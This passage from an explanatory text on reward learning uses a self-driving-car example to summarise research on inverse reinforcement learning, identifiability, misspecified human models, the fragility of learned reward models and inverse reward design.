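Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so a program that asks the most informative question will ask about those. It can also tell the person which features are still uncertain and ask her to concentrate on them.

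Merker and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that carried a kitchen utensil or a cup of coffee past obstacles and a person. They averaged their results over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. After five questions, the new prior led to 13.0% more reward than starting from the unmodified demonstrations. The gain was 11.3% after ten questions. The largest gain in any combination was 30.8%, after four questions.

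In a study with 12 people, the new prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and worked better together than either alone. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the researchers told the participants the goals in advance and gave the program a correct list of neglected features, so the study tests how well the questions work after a correct diagnosis. In the simulations, where the program had to make its own diagnosis, it sometimes discarded good information about a feature the teacher had handled well.

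Asking people to concentrate on one feature also has a drawback. In simulations with a single neglected feature, the explanations improved results at first, but results got worse as the questions continued. The answers showed how to handle that feature but not how to balance it against the others. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the highlighted feature, and another preferred to do the balancing themselves.

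The same problem would arise with our designer. If the engineer asks her to consider only the gap to the cyclist, she will choose the wider gap every time, and he still won't know how many minutes she would give up for it. He would do better to draw her attention to the cyclist and then ask her to judge the whole trip.

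## What demonstrations and answers cannot settle

Suppose our designer let the engineer record every trip she drove for ten years and answered every question he could think of. He would learn a lot, but he still couldn't be sure what reward she intended, because different rewards can lead to the same trips and answers. He would also have to make assumptions about her that her trips and answers couldn't confirm.

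### Different rewards, same behaviour

Our designer drives patiently on the road with the slow lorries if she loses 1 point for each minute and 1 point for each hard braking. She would drive the same way if she lost 10 points for each. She might also do so if she cared about nothing, since every plan would then be equally good.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) argue that some of this ambiguity is superficial. They call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same best policies in every possible environment. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number only changes the units. In tasks that never end, adding the same amount to every state also changes nothing, because the agent collects that amount whatever it does. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to rewards of 0,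 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Car trips do end, so a bonus of 2 points per minute would make our designer's car drive slowly to collect more points.

Potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, can disguise a reward more thoroughly. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential at each step:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

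The potential must be zero wherever the task ends. Suppose our designer's destination is 10 kilometres away, and the potential is minus the number of kilometres left. If we ignore discounting, the car earns 1 point for each kilometre it gets closer and loses 1 for each kilometre it strays, so every trip gains 10 points overall. Under her final reward, the patient, close-passing and jerky plans scored −20, −30 and −22, and they now score −10, −20 and −12. The plans rank in the same order, so nobody could tell from her driving which of the two rewards she had in mind.

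A car that crashes halfway also gains 10 points: 5 for the distance it covered and 5 when the crash ends the trip and the potential jumps to zero. Because the total is the same, the bonus doesn't favour crashing, unlike the progress bonuses that Knox and colleagues found in published driving rewards.

Chance creates another ambiguity. Suppose overtaking on a bend leads to a near miss 10% of the time. A reward of −10 for a near miss and 0 for a clear road averages −1, and so does a reward of +8 for a near miss and −2 for a clear road. A driver decides whether to overtake before she knows what will happen, so her decision depends only on the average. The engineer therefore can't tell from her decision whether she dreads near misses or enjoys them.

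### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions would still fit unlimited data, assuming that the person behaves exactly as the learning algorithm expects. In every row of the table, rewards for events that can't happen also remain undetermined.

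| Unlimited data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal, and nearly everything about places she never goes |
| Demonstrations that follow the softmax model | Potential-based shaping, and how an average reward divides between chance outcomes |
| Softmax choices between whole trips | Shaping that adds the same amount to every trip |
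| Softmax choices between stretches of any length | Nothing |
| Error-free choices between whole trips | At least the same shaping, and the scale of the rewards |
| Choices between gambles over whole trips | The same shaping, and the scale |

Answers can therefore settle some questions that demonstrations can't. To find out how our designer feels about near misses, the engineer can show her two clips of the bend, one with a near miss and one without.

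If a person makes softmax choices, meaning she is more likely to pick options she values more but sometimes errs, her choices reveal more about her preferences than error-free ones would. Her rate of error shows how strong her preferences are, but only if her sensitivity to differences in value is known. If it isn't, doubling all her reward weights and halving her sensitivity would give the same choice probabilities.

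Most of these ambiguities are harmless if the car drives in the environment where the engineer collected the data, because every reward that still fits the data leads to an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues point out an exception for error-free choices in environments that involve chance. Our designer ranks a crash below every completed trip whether her penalty is 1,000 or 1,000,000, so her ranking doesn't reveal which penalty she has in mind. But to save five minutes, a car with the smaller penalty would accept a crash risk of up to one in 200, while one with the larger penalty would accept only one in 200,000.

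Her slips would reveal the difference only in theory, because at sensitivity 1 and with a penalty of 1,000, she would choose the crash over a trip five minutes slower about once in $e^{995}$ attempts. The engineer would learn much more by asking what risk of a crash she would accept to save five minutes.

Ambiguity does more damage when the car moves to a new environment. On another bend, overtaking might lead to a near miss half the time. The reward that punishes near misses now gives overtaking an average of −5, and the one that favours them gives it +3, although both fitted her driving on the old bend perfectly. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's effects differ between the two environments, then for any average you choose, some reward that fits the demonstrations gives the action that average in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that depend on what happens after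 the action, so an engineer who can rule out such rewards avoids this particular problem.

Skalse and colleagues also show that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity about the reward if each kind rules out reward functions that the other allows. But they suggest collecting data from several environments, because most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities within a single environment.

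### Choosing what she faces

Amin and Singh give an example of how changing the environment can reveal what someone wants. A person in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. She may care only about x, or she may also like square y and pass through it when it is on the way. If the experimenter moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, and she goes to y, then she must care about y too.

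If an experimenter could set the effects of every action, a short procedure would recover the reward function up to its units:

1. Pair up the states and let the person choose, in each pair, whether to stay in one state or the other. Keep the winners and repeat until only the best state is left. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. In each of the other states, let her choose between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. Adjust the probability until she is indifferent.

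The second step repeats the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, with states in place of holidays. Each environment can test every state at once, so 1,000 states would need only about 27 environments: 10 to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 to place the others to within 0.01. But the person must always act optimally and reveal what she would do in every state.

Nobody can rearrange a city this freely, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter with a limited choice of environments. Their program picks the one guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions. They tested it on mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10 and five were worth 1. The best method that used a single maze still misjudged some square by more than 5 on average. They report that choosing a series of mazes identified the rewards effectively.

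Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the environment fixed and change the task. They split a person's reward into a part that applies to every task and a part specific to each task, which the agent knows. Their example is a car that earns its reward for parallel parking but boxes in the neighbouring cars, because the task reward doesn't include courtesy.

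Our engineer could use this to find the penalty for a close pass. He puts our designer in a driving simulator with cyclists and offers her a bonus of $B$ points if she arrives within 15 minutes. The patient plan scores −20 and the close-passing plan scores −15 − 3$c$ + $B$, so she is indifferent when

$$B = 3c - 5.$$

If she starts squeezing past cyclists when the bonus reaches 10, her penalty is 5. Her earlier ride had shown only that it was above 5/3. Each new bonus can halve the remaining range, so he can get a precise answer from a few demonstrations. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops the related idea of choosing a sequence of environments for the expert to act in.

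If the engineer can't choose the tasks, he may never identify her reward function, but the car can still learn to satisfy her. In Amin and colleagues' version of this problem, the car proposes a policy for each task, and she demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than $\epsilon$. With $d$ unknown weights, the car makes at most on the order of $d^2 \log(d/\epsilon)$ such mistakes, however many tasks there are. Doubling the number of weights roughly quadruples this limit.

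A limit on the number of mistakes doesn't limit how bad each one is, though, so she should judge the car's proposals before it acts on them. Amin and colleagues also argue that a shortfall she doesn't notice shouldn't count as a mistake, but a cyclist affected by it might disagree.

### Preferences and mistakes

So far the engineer has assumed that the designer usually picks the plan she likes better. Without that assumption, he can't learn anything about what she wants by watching her.

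Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's behavior alone does not determine her preferences. They divide her into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. The engineer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy.

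Suppose our designer always drives patiently on the road with the lorries. All of these explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses | Value to her of patient and jerky plans |
|---|---|---|
| To save time and avoid hard braking | Takes the better plan | −20 and −22 |
| Only to save time | Takes the worse plan | −20 and −16 |
| To waste time and brake hard | Takes the worse plan | 20 and 22 |
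| Nothing | Drives patiently regardless | 0 and 0 |
| To do exactly what she does | Takes the better plan | 1 and 0 |

The second explanation is more plausible than it looks. The driver may be in a hurry and wrongly believe that the patient plan is faster, or she may drive patiently out of habit. An engineer who concludes that she dislikes braking would then give her a car that makes her late.

Watching the driver on other roads doesn't solve the problem, because a planner can account for her behaviour on all of them. Asking her questions doesn't solve it either, because her answers are also behaviour. If she says she hates hard braking, she may in fact like it and have a planner that makes her say the opposite of what she wants.

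The possible loss is large. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the regret of a whole policy. If the engineer assumes nothing about her planner, then whatever policy the car follows, some reward function that fits her behaviour gives that policy at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Any explanation that fits has to reproduce her policy, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that policy. The explanation that she wants nothing and drives patiently regardless is hardly longer than that description, so it is about as simple as an explanation can get. Turning the true explanation into its opposite takes only two minus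 signs, one for the reward and one for the planner, so the two are almost equally simple.

This part of the argument depends on the choice of programming language, because someone could invent one in which the true explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, can be written briefly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation we would accept is much more complex than the silly ones, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include facts like these. As supporting evidence, they note that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational. Even if the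 conjecture is wrong, we still can't distinguish what the person wants from its exact opposite by choosing the simplest explanation.

People nevertheless work out one another's preferences routinely, and often agree on what they are. We readily believe that someone wants to give up smoking and keeps failing. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

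The engineer can rule out several of the explanations in the table with fairly modest assumptions. If our designer takes the better plan more often than the worse one, the second and third explanations fail. If the time and the braking are what she cares about, the last two fail as well. The softmax model with a positive sensitivity already includes the first assumption. Few people would object to either assumption, but the engineer can't check them by recording more trips.

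A designer might also look for evidence of how a person makes her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one hand could beat hers, and Bob is betting as if he had it, although he probably doesn't. Alice stays in. She may want his money and think the odds favour her, or she may make the same move because she wants to flatter him by losing and his confidence convinces her that he has the better hand. But if Alice were a computer program, her code would show whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

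Reading the code helps only if its labels mean what they seem to mean, and nobody can read a driver's brain the way they read code. The engineer can instead ask the designer to think aloud while she drives. If she says that a gap is too small to take without braking hard, the first explanation becomes more plausible, but only if he assumes that her words reflect her thinking.

### Slightly wrong about the person

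An engineer who makes sensible assumptions about our designer will still get some details wrong. Suppose each hard braking really takes 5 points off a plan's value to her. The jerky plan is then worth −46 and the patient one −20, so the softmax model predicts that she will almost never drive jerkily. But on one trip in 100 she is distracted and picks a plan at random, so she drives jerkily once in 200 trips.

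At sensitivity 1, the model predicts that many jerky trips only if the gap between the plans is as small as ln(199), or 5.3 points. The inferred penalty $b$ then satisfies 6$b$ − 4 = 5.3, so $b$ is about 1.55. Her lapses changed her behaviour by half a percentage point but cut the inferred penalty by more than two thirds. A car with that penalty would brake hard six times to save 10 minutes, but she would want it to do so only to save at least 30.

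If the engineer adds lapses to his model, he will no longer settle on 1.55. But he won't be able to tell a penalty of 5 from one of 50, because almost every jerky trip would be a lapse with either penalty.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask when small errors in the model of human behaviour lead to only small errors in the inferred reward. They first show that this can fail in tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. For any recorded demonstrations, there could be a person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the assumed model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward weights is more than half of the largest possible.

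Hong and colleagues construct such a person by changing her behaviour only at the exact actions in the recording. She might be especially likely to turn the wheel by 3.217 degrees, for example, but not by 3.218. They think real people are unlikely to behave like this.

Their second result gives a limit on the error:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

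The left side is the expected squared distance between the inferred weights $\tilde\theta$ and the true weights $\theta^*$. The right side contains the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual policy $\pi^*$ and the policy predicted by the model, $\tilde\pi$. The limit holds if both policies are strongly log-concave in the weights. Roughly, this means that making chocolate more rewarding never makes someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. The constant $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds.

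If $c$ is 1 and the average divergence is 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, so a typical error is at most about 0.2. If $c$ is 0.01, the limit on the squared error rises to 4, which allows a typical error of 2 points, too large to judge a penalty of 1. For our distracted designer, $c$ is close to zero. Once the model predicts that she will drive patiently on nearly every trip, a larger penalty hardly changes its predictions, so the theorem gives her engineer no useful limit on the error.

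Hong and colleagues also tested simulated biases in grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, and then used demonstrations from real people. In these tests, small errors in the model of the person did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. They found a simple navigation problem that violates the log-concavity condition, but many of the natural biases they tried satisfied it.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, partly because it measures error differently. The distance between two sets of weights can be a misleading measure of how much an error matters. Suppose a car's reward is −1 per minute and −5 per close pass. Multiplying both weights by 10 moves them a distance of about 46 but doesn't change how the car should drive. Weights of −0.01 and −0.05 are only about 0.1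 away from weights of 0.01 and 0.05, yet the two rewards rank every pair of trips in opposite orders.

Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order. They call a model robust to a particular error if every reward it could infer is within a chosen distance of the true one. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), derived exact conditions for safe inference but treated two rewards as either equivalent or not. With the finer measure, they conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which real data seldom provides, and don't establish how often log-concavity holds.

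I think both conclusions can be right, because Skalse and Abate ask what an engineer can guarantee, while Hong and colleagues' experiments show what happened with particular biases. The experiments may be enough for an engineer who can watch the car and correct it, but one who has to rely on the inferred reward without checking it needs the guarantee.

The kind of mistake matters as well as its size. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares two ways of inferring a person's reward, one using the correct model of her irrationality and the other always assuming a softmax chooser. In random decision problems and a driving task, using the wrong model did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further away. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that the nearby one must be almost as good.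 According to Hong and colleagues, the same research found that a person with a known bias can reveal her reward better than a perfectly rational one.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem limits the obvious remedy, which is to learn the person's biases along with her preferences. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and others tried in 2019 to learn biases from demonstrations of several similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

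Answers carry the same risk. For example, the engineer might assume that our designer judges by partial return when she judges by regret. Someone who only watches her can also be wrong about which options she considered. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that this mistake can be catastrophic.

### Features nobody listed

If the engineer had left close passes off his list of features, neither his questions nor demonstrations could have given them a weight. A designer could forget many other features of driving. Knox and colleagues list fuel consumption, wear on the car, obedience to the law, pollution and effects on nearby residents, among others.

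He can at least notice that something is wrong. If close passes aren't on his list of features, waiting behind the cyclists looks like a waste of five minutes, so his model gives our designer's choice a probability of 0.7%. One such choice could be a slip, but ten in a row would be practically impossible. If his program estimates her sensitivity as well as her weights, the sensitivity will come out near zero, as if she were choosing at random. A very low sensitivity is therefore a warning that either she is careless or a feature is missing. He can find out which by checking when she takes the slower plan. A careless driver would take it on any road, but she takes it only when there are cyclists, which suggests a missing feature.

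Once he suspects a missing feature, he can ask her to name it. If she finds it hard to put into words, she can show him instead. He puts a simulated car half a metre from a cyclist, where the problem is at its worst, and she steers it to a position she is comfortable with. After a few such examples, he can train a small neural network to output numbers that start high and fall along each path, and use its output as a new feature.

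A network trained on a person's examples of a feature might learn the wrong feature. If the person slows down whenever she moves away from an object, the network could learn to measure speed instead of distance, so she should give the designer some examples at a constant speed. The designer still needs comparisons or demonstrations to find the feature's weight in the reward.

A neural reward model needs no such list, but its training clips still have to cover the situations that matter. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens outside that coverage. Designers usually train an agent and a reward model together, and the agent produces new clips for comparison as it improves. McKinney and colleagues froze the trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. A reward model that had captured the task should have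 worked for both agents.

One test environment has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earns its true reward by staying in the inner room. The first agent mostly stayed there, so the clips showed little of the outer room. The reward model sometimes gave parts of the outer room a higher reward than anything in the inner one, because nothing in the data prevented it. Some new agents pursued these imaginary rewards and earned almost no true reward.

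Averaging five reward models solved the problem in this environment because the models seldom made the same mistake in the same place. All the new agents then did at least as well as the originals.

In a simulated running task, McKinney and colleagues gave the first agent more training between rounds of comparison. It ran better, but new agents trained on the resulting reward model ran worse. The comparisons had come mostly from good running, and the researchers suspect that the model had learned too little about bad running to guide a new agent. The tasks were simple, and the researchers say their remedies might not work at a larger scale. But human error can't explain the failures, because a program generated the answers from the true reward using the same softmax formula that the reward model assumed.

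Even good coverage isn't always enough. If the car's sensors don't register bicycles, a neural reward model can't learn to penalise close passes, however many clips of them our designer judges.

### Somebody else at the wheel

A demonstration shows what a person did, which may be far from what she wanted. Hong and colleagues mention people who move a robot arm badly because its interface is unfamiliar, which leads the robot to infer the wrong goal. Our designer might be unable to drive but could still say which of two trips she prefers, so this limit mostly affects demonstrations. However, she may also struggle to judge manoeuvres she has never attempted.

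The engineer could ask someone else to demonstrate. Suppose she hires a courier who dislikes hard braking exactly as much as she does, at 1 point each time. His employer pays him the equivalent of 1 point for every minute he saves, so each minute of driving lowers his score by 2 points. The patient plan is worth −40 to him, and the jerky one is worth −32 − 6 = −38, so he drives jerkily. The engineer assumes that each minute lowers his score by only 1 point and concludes that his penalty for a hard braking is below 2/3. He would have driven patiently on his day off, when nobody pays him to save time.

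Dividing the reward into two parts, as Amin and colleagues do, would prevent this mistake. If the engineer knows how the courier is paid, he can include the payment as the task reward and correctly conclude only that the penalty is below 4/3. He can't do the same for a habit, because he doesn't know what value to give it. A courier who spent years racing between deliveries may keep driving that way long after he stops being paid for it.

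This matters because the designer wants to know which parts of the courier's driving are worth copying. As Skalse and Abate point out, it would matter little if the engineer only wanted to imitate him. The engineer can show the designer recordings of the courier's trips alongside other ways of driving the same route and ask which she prefers. If she keeps rejecting the courier's driving, the engineer should stop treating it as evidence of what she wants.

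Even then, he will have learned only her preferences. Knox and colleagues think that a driving reward should serve passengers, cyclists, residents and regulators, among others, and that the weight each deserves may vary by region. As of 2021, they had found no research on how to measure how well a reward function serves the people it affects.

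## Treating the written reward as evidence

The engineer can also use the reward the designer wrote as evidence of what she wants. A car that simply maximises this reward treats it as a complete statement of what she wants, even on streets she never considered. Inverse reward design (IRD) assumes only that she wrote the reward because it made the car behave well in the environment she had in mind, so what she would want in other environments remains uncertain.

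Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret everyday speech. When someone says that some of the apples are red, we usually conclude that the others aren't, because she could easily have said that all of them were. An IRD agent similarly interprets the written reward by considering which other rewards the designer could have written and how it would have behaved under each of them.

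### Why she wrote this reward

Suppose our designer had only the road with the slow lorries in mind. She wrote a reward of −1 per minute, −1,000 per collision and −1 per hard braking, watched the car drive patiently, and was satisfied. IRD assumes that the better a reward makes the agent behave in that environment, judged by her intended reward, the more likely she is to write it:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \;\propto\; \exp\left(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi\right)$$

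Here $\tilde w$ stands for the weights she wrote, and $w$ for a candidate set of intended weights. $\tilde\phi$ contains the average feature totals of an agent that pursues $\tilde w$ in the environment she had in mind, so $w \cdot \tilde\phi$ is the value of its behaviour according to the candidate weights. This is the softmax choice model with whole reward functions as the options, and $\beta$ measures how good she is at writing them. Bayesian updating then gives

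$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi\right)}{Z(w)}\, P(w).$$

$P(w)$ is the prior. The normalising term $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over every reward she could have written.

Suppose the engineer thinks her real penalty for a hard braking is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, and that she could have written either 0, which makes the car drive jerkily, or 1, which makes it drive patiently. She writes 1. The patient trip is worth −20 to her under either real penalty, so the numerator is the same for both and only the normalising term differs. With $\beta = 1$, the calculation is the same as when he watched her drive patiently on this road, because in both cases she chose patient driving over jerky driving. The posterior probability that her real penalty is 1 is again 77%.

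Only the behaviour her number leads to therefore matters, not its exact value. A braking penalty of 50 would also have made the car drive patiently. Since no plan for this road includes a collision, the 1,000 is no evidence about how bad she thinks a collision is. Ignoring the size of the number seems right if she picked one that looked big, but it wastes information if she worked it out carefully. In that case the engineer should build her figure into the prior.

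### The cost of the normalising term

To calculate $Z(w)$, the engineer needs to know how the car would have behaved under every reward the designer might have written, and each one is a separate planning problem. This is easy with a few possible weights, but continuous weights give infinitely many planning problems, so he has to approximate.

He also has to decide which rewards she could have written. If her options for the braking penalty were 0, 1, 2 and 50, three of the four would have made the car drive patiently. The posterior probability of a penalty of 1 then drops from 77% to 65%, because she could easily have produced patient driving without caring much about it.

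Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first sums the exponential over a random sample of rewards. The second sums it over the trajectories possible in the environment, which turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning. The agent works out how it would behave under the written reward, treats that behavior as $\beta$ demonstrations by the designer, and infers her reward from them. In our example, setting $\beta$ to 2 is like watching her drive patiently twice, and the probability that the penalty is 1 rises to 91%.

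### A street with cyclists

Now the car turns into a street with three cyclists. The engineer has included close passes among the possible features. Before he saw her reward, he thought there was an 80% chance that she doesn't mind them and a 20% chance that she would subtract 5 points for each one.

Her reward doesn't change these odds, so the posterior is still 80% and 20%. There were no cyclists on the lorry road, so a weight on close passes would not have changed how the car drove there. The numerator and the normalising term are therefore the same whichever penalty she has in mind.

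This inference depends heavily on the environment she was thinking of. Suppose she had tested the same reward on the street with cyclists and been happy with the result, when she could have written a penalty of 5 instead. The probability that she minds close passes would then have fallen from 20% to about 0.001%.

| Plan | Penalty is 0 (80%) | Penalty is 5 (20%) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
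| Patient | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Close-passing | −15 | −30 | −18 | −30 |
| Jerky | −22 | −22 | −22 | −22 |

A car that plans by the average squeezes past the cyclists, because −18 is better than −20. The average penalty is 1, so the car behaves as if it were sure that she minds close passes only slightly. It would wait behind them only if a penalty of 5 had a probability above one third.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the agent plan for the worst case. It draws a sample of weights from the posterior, scores each trajectory $\xi$ by the weights that are least favourable to it, and picks the trajectory with the best of these scores:

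$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{w}\; w \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

On this street, the worst case for the close-passing plan is −30, so the car takes the patient plan.

### Lavaland

To test the method, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the story of Alice and her robot into a grid world called Lavaland. The robot has to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. The map Alice has in mind is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers compared a robot that took the written reward literally with robots that used IRD and planned for the worst case, and measured how often each type entered lava.

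In the easier version, the robot had a feature for each type of terrain, including lava. Any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour on Alice's map, so the IRD robots treated the weight she had written as unreliable. They avoided the lava, while the literal robot could drive through it.

In another version, the robot had two sensors that both identified the terrain correctly on Alice's map. On the test maps, one sensor classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. A robot that took its reward literally could head for the lava if that reward relied on the second sensor. The IRD robots could not determine which sensor Alice's reward should depend on, so they preferred a target that both sensors recognised.

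The harder version had no feature for lava. The robot received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a different distribution for each terrain, and lava had a distribution of its own. Alice wanted to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. She could turn this into a reward in two ways:

- **From the raw numbers.** She collected 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains and fitted a linear formula that predicted the reward from the 50 numbers. The IRD robots did about as well as in the easier version. Many formulas fit the familiar terrains equally well, and some of them give lava a low score, so a robot that plans for the worst case stays away from it.
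- **From a classifier.** She trained a program to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and attached the rewards to the labels. All the robots did worse. The classifier had to give lava one of the three familiar labels, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava square as the target.

The lava experiments show that an agent can avoid a danger that its designer forgot, even when nobody gave it a feature for that danger. But the researchers picked the rewards at random in the easier versions and fixed them in advance in the harder one, rather than having people write them. They also warn that IRD won't work well if none of the candidate rewards resembles the true one. For example, if the robot had received each terrain's colour as three numbers, probably no weighted sum of those numbers would have described what Alice wanted.

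### The price of caution

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids things its designer would love, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. Our designer's car might come across a new tunnel that cuts the trip to 12 minutes. The engineer is 95% sure that she would treat it like any other road, but there is a 5% chance that she dislikes tunnels as much as 10 extra minutes of driving. The tunnel scores −12.5 on average but −22 in the worst case. Because the car compares worst cases, it stays on the patient route, which scores −20.

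Worst-case planning also ignores how likely the worst case is. The tunnel's worst case would still be −22 even if the chance that she dislikes tunnels were one in a thousand. In practice, the car plans using only the weights in its sample, so a rare dislike affects its decision only if the sample includes it.

The car's decision can also depend on how the engineer defines a feature. Suppose he counts wide passes instead of close ones, and each is worth either 0 or 5 points to her. The patient plan includes three wide passes, so it scores −20 or −5, while the close-passing plan scores −15 either way. Her preferences are the same as before, because the close-passing plan is still either 5 points better or 10 points worse. But its worst case is now −15 and the patient plan's is −20, so the car passes the cyclists closely.

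This happens because rewards have meaning only in comparison with other rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried scoring each trajectory relative to the starting state, the average behaviour on the training map, or the other trajectories available. The third roughly measures how far a plan could fall short of the best plan under the same weights. The patient plan could fall short by about 5 points and the close-passing plan by about 10, whichever way the engineer counts passes. The car therefore waits behind the cyclists. It would also take the tunnel, because taking it could lose her about 2 points and avoiding it could lose her 8.

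In Lavaland, however, comparing with behaviour on the training map worked best. The researchers think this is because the test maps were similar enough that the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. They expect the best comparison to depend on the situation.

They also found that the robots were more reliable if they looked for the worst weights separately at each step. When a robot uses one set of weights for a whole trajectory, its sample has to contain a single reward that penalises every danger on the map. When it considers each step separately, different rewards in the sample can penalise different dangers. This makes the robot even more cautious, since it can assume the worst about several things that would never all be true together.

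### One reward per environment

If the designer can say what she wants on the street with cyclists, the car doesn't have to be so cautious there. Normally, she would have to find a single reward that works on both roads, and a change that fixes the car's driving on one road might spoil it on the other. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let her write a separate reward for each environment and have the program combine them.

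Averaging the weights wouldn't work. Suppose she writes −1 per minute and −1 per hard braking for the lorry road. On another day, she writes −10 per minute and −50 per close pass for a street where the car never needs to brake hard. If we count missing weights as zero, the averages are −5.5 per minute, −0.5 per hard braking and −25 per close pass. With these averages, the patient plan scores −110 on the lorry road and the jerky plan scores −91, so the car drives jerkily, which neither reward was meant to encourage.

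Ratner and colleagues treat each reward as evidence about how the car should behave in its own environment, and multiply the probabilities:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w_1, \dots, \tilde w_N) \;\propto\; P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, M_i)$$

$M_i$ is the environment she wrote reward $\tilde w_i$ for. Her first reward is evidence that she would give up more than 40 seconds to avoid braking hard once, and her second that she would give up more than 100 seconds to avoid one close pass. It doesn't matter that the two rewards use different units. But they don't settle whether the car should brake hard or squeeze past the cyclists when it can't wait, so she would need to write a third reward for a street where it has to choose.

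Two studies tested this with people recruited online. In the first, 30 participants used sliders to set the reward weights for five grid worlds, once with a separate reward for each and once with a single reward for all five. In the second, 60 participants did the same for a simulated robot arm moving around a table, a vase and a person. On average across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time, and the resulting behaviour in new environments had 69.8% less regret. Participants also rated it 84.6% higher for ease.

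Part of this improvement could have come from treating the rewards as evidence, rather than from writing them separately. To check, Ratner and colleagues also applied IRD to the single rewards. In the grid worlds, IRD improved the robot's behaviour in new environments, which is some evidence that it works on rewards that people have written. Separate rewards still did significantly better.

Three follow-up studies with 80 participants each looked at when the method helps most:

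- **How many features each environment contains.** Separate rewards helped most when each grid world had three or four of the five types of terrain. With two, both methods were easy, and with all five, writing a reward for one environment was about as hard as writing one for all of them.
- **How many environments there are.** Separate rewards saved a significant amount of time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine. They led to less regret overall.
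- **How many rewards would work.** Participants took longer on environments where few rewards produced the right path. But once they had found one, it was better evidence of the true reward.

In all of these studies, the participants could see the path the robot was supposed to take, so they only had to find weights that produced it. Our designer would also have to decide what the robot should do.

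### Choosing between rewards

Even a reward that works perfectly in the environment it was written for shows only which outcome the designer likes best there. *Active Inverse Reward Design* illustrates this with a program that buys plane tickets. Alice would pay \$5 extra to avoid a layover and \$3 extra to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks a \$7 nonstop daytime flight, the best one available, and never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights.

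The remedy is to restrict her choice to two rewards that both ignore layovers. One leads the program to buy a \$6 overnight flight and the other an \$8 daytime flight. She would prefer the \$7 flight to either, but by picking the reward that leads to the \$8 flight, she reveals that she dislikes flying overnight.

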